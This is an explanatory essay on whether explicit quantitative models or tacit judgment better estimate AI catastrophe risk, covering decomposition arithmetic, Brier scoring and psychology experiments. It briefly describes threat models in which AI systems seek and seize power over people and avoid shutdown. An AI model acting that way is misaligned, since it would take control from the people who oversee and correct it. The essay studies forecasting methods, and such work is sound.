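# Do explicit quantitative models indicate better reasoning about AI risk than tacit judgment?

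## Explicit models, tacit judgment and how forecasts are scored

Some people estimate the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with an explicit model, which is a written set of inputs and a rule for combining them into a number that others can recompute. Others rely on tacit judgment, which draws on knowledge they cannot fully put into words or rules. They usually estimate "p(doom)", the field's term for the probability that AI causes human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They disagree about whether building a model is evidence of good reasoning or mainly lets others see how the person reasoned.

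Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, relied on judgment to estimate the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe within the next few decades. In the interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the interviewer put to him a figure of about 20 percent within 20 years. Hinton replied "More or less, yes", and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". A few months earlier, he had given a range of 10 to 20 percent and called it a "wild guess", as Beatrice Nolan reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

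Molly Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), went about a similar question differently. Hickman, a computer scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute, borrowed a six-step breakdown from a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The inputs were 80 percent that powerful enough AI systems become feasible, 95 percent that people then want to build them, 80 percent that safe ones prove harder to build than dangerous ones, 60 percent that some of the dangerous ones seek power over people, 55 percent that they succeed, and 80 percent that their success amounts to an existential catastrophe:

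0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 ≈ 0.161

The result, 16.1 percent, is fairly close to Hinton's, though Hickman's deadline is about 25 years later. The closeness means little, because Hickman got 1.7 percent when using a colleague's breakdown, which was based on whether AI has the motive, means and opportunity at the same time. A clearer difference is that critics can change the inputs to Hickman's estimate, whereas Hinton's forecast has only a final figure to dispute. Someone who thinks 55 percent is too high for a successful seizure of power, for example, can put in 20 percent and get 5.8 percent overall.

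### Four practices

Calling a forecast "quantitative" can mean any of four things, and a person can do each without the others.

Hinton stated a number without showing how he reached it. A figure such as "about 20 percent" doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it, but it avoids the confusion that words like "probable" can cause. Hickman recounts that in the 1960s Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to turn the stock phrases of intelligence reports into probabilities, and found that "probable" might mean 30 percent to one person and 80 percent to another.

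Hickman's method was decomposition: splitting a question into parts, estimating each, and combining the answers by arithmetic. It is also possible to split the question and stop there. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace a chain that starts with a hazardous use or behaviour of AI and runs through its spread, the failure of attempts to intervene and the failure of recovery. They argue that every link needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes one step further and supplies the arithmetic:

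p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. p₃ and p₄ cover the ways it could fail to be well aligned and open to correction. Two separate paths lead to doom, so their probabilities add. Readers can accept the formula and still disagree about all four numbers.

In a simulation, the modeller gives each uncertain input a range, and a computer runs the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The spread of results reflects the doubt about the inputs. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published an example in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Every varying input follows a triangular distribution, for which the modeller chooses a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. In most of the 40 runs that METR plotted,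 AI automates 99 percent of AI research and development by the early to mid 2030s. Such a model calculates how quantities such as the level of software change over time, rather than assigning a probability to each event in a list. Running it more times adds no observations, because the dates still depend on guesses about the inputs.

Fitting a formula to past outcomes does start from observations. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task in a set takes a human expert, then have AI agents attempt the tasks. They fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating each agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon. Computing it from these past results requires no view about the future, but extending it forward requires choosing a model of how time horizons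 change. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Tacit judgment, and its place inside models

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the remark that "There are things that we know but cannot tell", and his main example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements, cannot say what they are, and may have quite wrong ideas about them. The difficulty is not that nobody has found the rule. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, writes it down: a rider who is tipping over by an angle *a* while moving at speed *v* must steer into a curve on the side of the fall, with a radius *r* that obeys

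r ∝ v² / a

A beginner can learn this by heart and still fall off. Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

He thought much expert perception works the same way, and gave the example of medical students, who spend weeks learning to see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when questioned.

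In each of these cases, there is evidence of the knowledge besides the person's confidence, because the bicycle stays up or the subject braces at the right moment. Hinton's 20 percent has no such evidence behind it yet. He gives reasons for worry, chiefly that AI agents will find that gaining power and avoiding shutdown help them reach whatever other goals they have, but he doesn't explain why those reasons lead to 20 percent rather than 5 or 50. The number may reflect tacit knowledge or only a guess, and an outsider can't tell which from the number alone.

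Polanyi did not think the tacit and the explicit were sharply divided. People can make a skill more explicit by attending to its parts, as motion studies do, but someone still has to understand and apply the result, and he concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Models of AI risk likewise combine explicit structure with tacit judgment. Hickman's estimates of 80 percent for feasibility and 55 percent for a successful seizure of power were not derived from a record of past cases. Larger models also depend on judgment. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how far language models change each parameter of a risk scenario. They work individually at first, give a best guess with a confidence interval, and follow a four-step protocol meant to reduce overconfidence. This structured way of obtaining numerical judgments from specialists is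 called expert elicitation, and the nuclear industry uses it too. It makes the experts' judgment more disciplined but still relies on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, attributes the growing use of elicitation partly to a need to make up for tests of AI systems that do not measure what the risk models require.

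Judgment shapes a model's structure as well as its inputs. METR's simulation draws each input independently. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independence and that modellers rarely justify the assumption. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling these correlations properly takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five.

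Tacit judgment also draws on explicit models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* starts from METR's fitted trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the best AI system at the end of 2026. It then raises the median guess to 24 hours because recent progress looked as if it might be faster than the long-run trend. Hickman similarly recommends trying several breakdowns and averaging them, with more weight on the ones that make sense, before you "go with your gut". Explicit models and tacit judgment therefore differ in degree, according to how much of the reasoning behind the number is written down.

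### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Hinton's 20 percent is a credence, and so is each of Hickman's six inputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Bayesian statistics treats experts' probabilities as "degrees of belief" that new information can change.

Five of Hickman's inputs are also conditional probabilities, which means that each gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The 95 percent is not the chance that people will want to build powerful AI. It is the chance that they will want to if it is feasible. The rule for combining the two is

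P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

which gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 for the first two steps. The events need not be independent of each other. But the forecaster does have to estimate the second number as if the first event had already happened, and critics of long chains of multiplied premises doubt that people manage this.

Once outcomes are known, a forecaster's credences can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Collins explains both in *Expert Political Judgment* through the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political and economic predictions over nearly two decades. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events a forecaster calls 10 percent likely should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster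 can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate badly. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) examined 85 rain forecasts with the opposite fault. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasts did discriminate. But when the stated probability was 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time.

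Brier proposed a score that responds to both qualities. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

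Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80 percent likely. Saying 0.8 gives her an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1 worsens the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 0.5 worsens it to 0.25.

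His own worked example shows how the score rewards discrimination. It covers ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, while the real forecasts, which moved up and down with the weather, scored 0.095. (Brier also added in the squared gap for "no rain", so his published figures are twice as large.)

### Why the dispute is hard to settle for AI risk

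These methods work for rain forecasts because there are many days to score and the outcomes are known quickly. An AI catastrophe is a single case, and its outcome isn't known yet. Suppose the deadlines pass without one. Hinton's 0.20 then scores 0.04, Hickman's 0.161 scores about 0.026, and Hickman's other figure, 0.017, scores about 0.0003. The lowest forecast gets the best score regardless of how it was made, just as the highest would if the catastrophe happened. A single outcome cannot establish calibration in either case, since an event that really is 20 percent likely fails to occur four times out of five.

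Past cases cannot fill the gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of p(doom) concern scenarios that have never occurred, and that there is no standard method for producing such estimates. Jackson and colleagues draw a comparison with insurers, who can check a model of flood risk against flood records. AI risk models have no such record, and waiting for one would defeat their purpose, which is to help people prevent these events. The workshop's participants suggested partial substitutes, including sensitivity analysis, which means varying a model's inputs to see which ones most affect the result. This can expose a fragile model, but a model with stable results could still be wrong.

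Forecasts on smaller questions about AI can be scored. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model's estimated time horizon was already about 12 hours, and the forecaster who had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026 conceded that the guess was too low. Psychologists have also run experiments and tournaments in which people answer many questions whose answers soon become known. Evidence about who reasons well has to come from sources like these, and applying it to a catastrophe that may be decades away requires a further judgment that nobody has been able to score.

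## What would make model-building evidence of good reasoning

The claim that explicit models indicate better reasoning has at least three versions, and experiments and tournaments can test it only once the version is specified. The cause claim is that building a model makes a person more accurate. The selection claim is that accurate people tend to build models. The checking claim is that a model lets other people find errors in the reasoning. Evidence for one version may have no bearing on the others.

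### Cause, selection and checking

Hickman observes that experienced forecasters like to use quantitative models, as the selection claim would predict. She also makes the cause claim, since she thinks a model is almost always worth the effort because practice in splitting up questions and choosing specific probabilities trains a forecaster's intuition. That benefit would remain even if the forecaster threw the model away. But her observation about experienced forecasters isn't evidence of the benefit. They might build models because they enjoy arithmetic, and they might forecast just as well without them.

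Modelling could also help people without being a sign of skill. Recipes help most people cook better, but using one isn't a sign of a good cook, because many of the best cooks don't need one. Modelling might improve everyone's estimates a little but appeal mainly to people with poor unaided judgment. Those people could end up no more accurate than forecasters who never build models, even though each of them would do worse without one. The claim that modelling improves reasoning also doesn't require anyone else to check the model, since a forecaster can learn a lot from a spreadsheet that nobody else sees.

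Explicit models could make reasoning easier to check even if building them did not improve people's reasoning and better reasoners were no more likely to build them. In September 2022, Hickman estimated the chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he could leave the post, gave each a small probability, and calculated the chance that none of them would happen. She got 72 percent, while the combined forecast on her forecasting platform was 94 percent. Xi kept the post. The model probably made her forecast worse, but anyone who saw her list could have found its faults. It is easy to keep adding unlikely events to such a list, and their probabilities are hard to judge. She had also treated the events as independent, although Xi could not both retire and lose the post in a coup.

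Evidence for the cause claim has to concern accuracy, because modelling can change people's minds without improving their forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecasters report that better modelling pushed back their median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, and changed their views more than new data about AI had. Nobody will know whether it made them more accurate until AI automates coding or fails to. If the new date is right, their previous model, which was also explicit, was wrong by several years.

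Researchers would need a different study for each claim. To test whether building models improves forecasts, they could randomly assign people to build models or not, then score both groups' forecasts. To test whether better forecasters tend to build models, they could record which forecasters build them and compare their scores with those of forecasters who don't. To test whether explicit models let readers find errors, they could give readers models with known errors and count how many the readers find.

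### A published model as a sign

Readers of an analysis want to know how far it should change their views and how much expertise its author has, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a guide for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A reader who can't judge the expertise directly might treat a published model as a sign of it. The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio: how much more often it appears among good reasoners than among poor ones. The reader multiplies the odds by this ratio:

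odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of careful reasoners publish models and 30 percent of careless ones do. The likelihood ratio for publishing a model is then 0.60 / 0.30 = 2. If a reader initially thinks an author is equally likely to be careful or careless, a published model raises the odds that the author is careful to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If the author publishes no model, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57, and the probability falls to 36 percent.

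For example, if 60 of 100 careful authors and 30 of 100 careless authors publish models, then 60 of the 90 authors with models are careful, compared with 40 of the 110 without. A reader who ignored everyone without a model would ignore 40 of the 100 careful authors.

Now suppose that publishing models starts to win people grants or respect, and the invented rates rise to 90 percent for careful reasoners and 80 percent for careless ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.125, so a model raises an even prior that its author is careful to only 53 percent. The absence of a model becomes slightly more informative than before and lowers that prior to 33 percent, because 10 of every 100 careful authors and 20 of every 100 careless ones still publish none. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that higher stakes can make an action reveal more about people's ability to game it, but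 *Stakes and Signals* (2024) describes a Brazilian test whose scores became more informative when the stakes rose.

A reader can learn more if an expert checks the models. Suppose the original rates still hold, every published model is checked, and 80 percent of the careful authors' models pass, compared with 40 percent of the careless authors' models. These pass rates are invented too. Models from 48 careful and 12 careless authors then pass, so a pass raises the probability that an author is careful to 80 percent. Models from 12 careful and 18 careless authors fail, so a fail lowers that probability to 40 percent, barely above the figure for an author who publishes no model.

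The prior also matters. If one author in ten is careful, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability that an author is careful from 10 percent to only 18 percent.

The selection claim implies a ratio above 1. The cause claim also raises the ratio, unless modelling appeals mainly to weak reasoners, as in the comparison with recipes. The checking claim is compatible with a ratio of 1, which would mean that careful and careless people publish models equally often. A reader would then learn nothing about an author from the existence of a model, but could still search it for mistakes.

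### The argument for explicit models

The argument that models lead to better estimates of AI risk has four premises:

1. Writing a model down exposes its assumptions.
2. People correct assumptions that have come into view.
3. Corrected assumptions give more accurate estimates.
4. All of this carries over to AI risk.

If these are true, explicit models should tend to produce better estimates of AI risk than tacit judgment does.

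In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, defends the premise that writing a model down exposes its assumptions. He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model, usually an implicit one with hidden assumptions that nobody has tested for consistency. In his view, people choose only whether to write their models down.

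An explicit model can still leave assumptions hidden. The AI Futures Project model implicitly treats progress on training data as proportional to progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, points this out, but a reader who only looked through the model's inputs could easily miss it. Researchers could test whether models expose assumptions better than prose does by giving some outsiders a model and others a prose argument for the same estimate, then comparing how many assumptions each group can identify.

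Exposing a model's weaknesses doesn't guarantee that they get corrected either. In 2020, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model that used trends in computing power to forecast when AI would match human abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts that Cotra openly said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation a task requires, than on any other main component. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist pointed out the same weakness. Yet Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model still used a rate that was much too low. Correction requires a critic who knows the right figure, or at least where to look for it, and a modeller who responds. The relevant evidence is in models' revision histories, which can show how many errors outsiders report and how many of those the modellers fix.

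Correcting an error can make a model's estimate less accurate, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the right inputs to a two-step model are 50 percent and 20 percent, which multiply to 10 percent. A modeller who puts in 25 percent and 40 percent also gets 10 percent. If a critic corrects only the 25 percent, the estimate rises to 20 percent, twice what it should be. Critics may also be selective, since people who find an estimate alarmingly high have more reason to look for the errors that raised it than for those that lowered it. Researchers could test the premise that corrections improve accuracy by scoring forecasts before and after revision on questions with known answers.

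Epstein doesn't need this premise. He lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build models, and observes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes even though it can't predict when or where the next one will strike. His case for explicit models mostly supports the checking claim, and would hold even if models did not improve forecasts.

Whether the argument applies to AI risk depends partly on who is available to correct the models. A critic of a model of AI-assisted biological attacks, for example, may need to understand both biology and how companies develop AI. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that experts are scarce in general and that few know both AI development and the areas of risk. They were discussing who could supply inputs to risk models, but the same shortage would limit who can check the models. The best available evidence for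 this premise would compare people who did and did not use models on questions about AI that already have answers, though those questions would concern ordinary AI progress rather than catastrophe.

The argument's conclusion is also about estimates that people have had time to correct. A model's first draft may be poor even if the tenth is excellent, and critics may be responsible for the improvement. A model is evidence that its author reasons well only if good reasoners are more willing than poor ones to invite correction, which is a form of the selection claim.

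### The argument that the important knowledge is tacit

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. The hard part of estimating AI risk is knowing which considerations matter.
2. That knowledge is largely tacit.
3. A person can build a model without it.

It follows that a model is weak evidence that its author has the knowledge that matters.

An old engineering story illustrates the argument. A factory calls back a retired engineer to find out why a machine keeps breaking down. He watches it for a while, then marks the faulty part with chalk. When the company asks him to itemise his large bill, he charges a few dollars for the chalk mark and the rest for knowing where to put it. People who make this argument see the equations in a forecasting report as the chalk mark, and think the judgment behind them is worth more.

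Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, criticised forecasts like Cotra's in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected researchers to discover new approaches to AI that would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Better inputs would not solve that problem, because the model would still leave out the new approaches.

Yudkowsky's essay opens with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who projected in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky's character objects that the future is hard to predict, and the imaginary Moravec replies that this sounds like "a fully general counterargument", one that would work against any prediction. The same reply applies to the premise that the hard part is knowing what matters. Any model might leave out something important, so a critic has to identify the omission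 or have a record of noticing omissions. Studies of failed forecasts could show whether omitted considerations or bad inputs cause more error.

It is less clear that the knowledge is tacit. Yudkowsky put his objection into words, and once someone has named a consideration, a modeller can try to include it. The ability to notice it, or to judge how much weight it deserves, may still be tacit, just as Polanyi's cyclist can learn the formula for balance and still be unable to ride. It would help to know whether novices can learn the skill from written instructions or have to work alongside an expert, and whether experts' unexplained judgments beat simple formulas in fields where outcomes are known quickly.

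It is easier to support the premise that people can build models without this knowledge, because a simple model requires only a list of steps and some multiplication. The modeller can even choose the answer first and then pick inputs that produce it. Hickman's six inputs gave 16.1 percent. Lowering each by a little under a fifth, to 66, 78, 66, 49, 45 and 66 percent, gives about 5 percent, and the new inputs don't look obviously less reasonable than hers. To test the premise directly, researchers could ask experts and novices to model the same question, then ask judges who don't know who built each model to tell the experts' models from the novices'.

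If people with and without the important knowledge publish models about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone can accept this and still value models for checking. The two arguments conflict more directly over whether people with tacit knowledge can use it to improve a model. If they can say that a particular input is too high or that a step is missing, they can pass on what they know through the model. If they only sense that the answer is wrong, someone has to decide whether to trust them or the model.

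Two of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project model faced that decision. Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition was that the full automation of coding was no more than five years away. He gave this some weight because an earlier forecast of his, which he describes as almost entirely intuitive, had held up well. But he thought the intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model, which implied a later date. Lifland instead adjusted the model's result. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He published his reasons for the adjustment but chose its size by judgment, so a reader who reruns the model with his inputs will get a date about a year and a half earlier than his own estimate.

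## Splitting a question into parts: the arithmetic of error and the experiments

Decomposition is the simplest way to build an explicit model, and psychologists have tested it since the 1970s on questions with known answers. Their experiments bear on the cause claim, that modelling makes people more accurate. Most of them compare decomposition with holistic estimation, in which people estimate the final quantity directly instead of estimating its parts. Each method is sometimes more accurate, and simple arithmetic explains much of when each one is.

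### How errors combine

Suppose the answer to a question is the product of *n* factors, and a forecaster estimates each one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the error in the logarithm of the answer is the sum of the errors in the logarithms of the factors. If those errors are independent and each has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, their variances add up to *n* times *s*², and therefore

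total error = s × √n

If an estimate is the product of five factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5). Some of the factors are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If all five errors go in the same direction, nothing cancels and the result is off by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

Real errors often fall between these cases. If every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the formula becomes

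total error = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the errors in the five factors have a correlation of 0.5, the answer is typically off by a factor of about 15. That is roughly three times the error when they are independent, even though the forecaster knows each factor just as well.

A holistic guess is better when its error is smaller than this total. Someone whose holistic guesses are typically off by a factor of 3 would do worse with the five parts above. Someone typically off by a factor of 10 would do better with the parts if their errors were independent, but worse if the errors all went in the same direction. To beat a holistic guess that is off by a factor of 10, each of the five estimates has to be within a factor of about 2.8 if their errors are independent, or about 1.6 if they all err in the same direction.

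The same reasoning applies to adding detail. Replacing one estimate that is off by a factor of 2 with two new ones helps only if each new estimate is off by less than a factor of about 1.6, assuming their errors are independent.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, say that decomposition should be used when the final quantity is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts do not have a strong positive correlation. They warn that correlated errors can make decomposition dangerous, though people tend to see it as safe. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high.

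### Experiments on quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, ran one of the earliest direct tests. They gave 151 business school students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. A random half of each class answered directly, and the other half estimated the parts. For the tobacco question, these were the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, pipes or cigars or chewed tobacco, how much each kind of user consumed per day, the number of cigarettes in a pound, and the share of the crop that was exported.

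The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an answer five times too high and one five times too low both score 5. In the first group of students, the median error on the tobacco question was 103 for direct estimates and 2.1 for decomposed ones. The gap was smaller in the other two groups. Across all three groups, 64 percent of the direct estimates for tobacco were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the decomposed ones. Of the 13 comparisons, decomposition did significantly better in nine and slightly worse in one.

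The gains were largest where the students knew least. For the number of families in the country, which most of them knew roughly, the median error was about 1.3 with either method. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools sent to a radio contest to win a free rock concert. The answer was 66.5 million. In one group, decomposition cut the median error from 831 to 148, which was still too large for the answer to be useful.

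The researchers built the models these students used, and much of that work was choosing parts about which people had fairly good general information. In a small side test, 11 students who had to split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who were given a split. The differences were not statistically significant with so few people, but the comparison matters for AI risk because forecasters there usually have to find the right parts themselves.

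MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps only with quantities that are both uncertain and very large. They first reexamined data from a 1988 study by MacGregor and two colleagues. On six problems with large, uncertain answers, decomposition reduced the typical error from 99 to 3.0. On five problems with smaller answers that people roughly agreed about, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, it raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3.

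They then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate ten quantities either directly or in parts. The table gives the average error for each method, on the same scale as before, where 1 is a perfect answer.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
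| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the country, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
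| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities, though the improvements for shoes and trousers were too small to be significant. It did worse on three of the four small ones.

The obscurity of a question did not reliably predict whether decomposition would help. By far the largest loss came on Argentine immigration, one of the most obscure questions, where decomposition made the error nearly ten times larger. For wheat, it made the error between six and seven times smaller, even though people who estimated directly rated their knowledge of the two topics about the same, at 2.15 out of 10 for immigration and 2.24 for wheat.

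The results differed because people's estimates of the parts for wheat varied less from person to person than their direct estimates of the total, while for immigration the parts varied just as much as the total. The immigration breakdown also replaced a question about a few thousand people with a calculation that started from the population of the United States, a few hundred million, and the median estimate of that population was off by a factor of nearly 2. So decomposition can make even a poor holistic guess worse if the forecaster knows no more about the parts than about the total.

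Few people have an intuitive sense of large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 study, as published, gave the number of postcards in the radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Nobody caught the error in proofreading, and later papers repeated the figure without anyone objecting. Breaking a question into percentages and daily habits lets people avoid such numbers, which is probably why it worked so well for some of the large quantities.

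In these experiments, decomposition mainly removed enormous errors and did not make answers precise. Only 9.0 percent of decomposed estimates came within 10 percent of the true value, compared with 10.9 percent of direct ones. Both groups expected to do far better, although people who decomposed the questions were a little less overconfident. They thought 32.6 percent of their answers would be that close, while people who estimated directly thought 38.9 percent would.

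MacGregor and Armstrong describe two other studies from 1993. Consistent with the pattern for large numbers, Hora, Dodd and Hora found that decomposition was more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, one of which was a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin told their subjects the US population, and the subjects reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong had not asked their own subjects how hard each part was, and thought afterwards that they perhaps should have.

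All these studies tested individuals who filled in somebody else's breakdown. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues (2026) studied groups that discussed estimation problems in online chatrooms and could work out their own approach. In a study with 500 participants, groups that spontaneously broke problems into simpler parts made smaller errors. This fits the selection claim, since better groups may simply have been more inclined to break problems down. A second study, with 240 participants, tested the cause claim. Groups told to decompose the problem did better than groups told to combine their initial guesses.

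That comparison is demanding because combining guesses already reduces error well. In a third study, with 160 participants, decomposition helped groups more than individuals. One plausible reason is that group members know about different parts of the question. Someone who doesn't know how many piano tuners a city has may still know how often a piano needs tuning, and others can object when a number looks wrong. An AI forecaster who builds a model alone gets less of this benefit than a team.

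### Experiments on probabilities

Estimates of AI risk are mostly probabilities, and there are two common ways to split one. A forecaster can treat the outcome as a chain of events that must all happen and multiply their conditional probabilities, as Hickman did. Or she can pick a related event, ask how likely the outcome is with and without it, and take a weighted average:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

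This is the law of total probability. Suppose a company wants to know the chance that a product will launch late. It estimates a 30 percent chance that a supplier will miss a deadline, an 80 percent chance of a late launch if the supplier does, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a late launch is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38 percent.

Errors combine differently in an average than in a product. If the 30 percent is right and the other two estimates are each typically off by 10 percentage points, independently, the answer is typically off by only 7.6 points. If both estimates are 10 points too high, the answer is also 10 points too high, but no more. The reduction in error from 10 points to 7.6 depends on knowing the weights. If the 30 percent is also typically off by 10 points, the typical error in the answer rises to 9.7 points, and the company would do almost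 as well with a direct guess that is typically off by 10.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a general expression for the random error in a decomposed probability from the characteristics of the assessments that go into it. They used it to calculate the percentage by which decomposition changes the error compared with direct assessment. The expression covers random error, which is the scatter in a person's answers, but not the error from a mistaken belief that pushes every answer the same way.

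A forecaster also can't keep reducing the error just by adding more related events. In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, Andradóttir and Bier (1997) point out that earlier analyses assumed people would estimate each part equally well however many parts there were, which is mathematically impossible for some of the quantities involved. When they let the quality of the estimates vary with the number of events, they found cases where decomposition always helped, cases where it never did, and cases where it helped only near the best number of events.

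Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested the averaging method in two experiments. Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, directly and through a related event. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to see how stable the answers were, and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, from the same family as the Brier score. The answers that went through a related event were more stable and more accurate. The researchers attributed this to the arithmetic, which reduced random errors and made overly extreme probabilities less common.

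Neither effect requires the students to have understood the questions any better. If a person says 95 percent when she should say 75, any procedure that pulls her answer towards the middle will improve her score. A simpler method, such as asking the same question twice and averaging the answers, might also provide this benefit.

The results for compound events are less favourable. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, asked 36 people to forecast real events, both simple and compound. The researchers also calculated compound forecasts from the probabilities and conditional probabilities the same people gave for the separate events. The calculated forecasts were no better in calibration or discrimination than the compound forecasts people made directly.

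The same study offers a likely explanation. To the researchers' surprise, the subjects' holistic forecasts of compound events were about as good as their forecasts of simple ones. Splitting a question into parts cannot help much if the parts are no easier to forecast. The study also found that coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability, was not closely related to accuracy. A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so a model's consistent arithmetic is weak evidence that its inputs are right.

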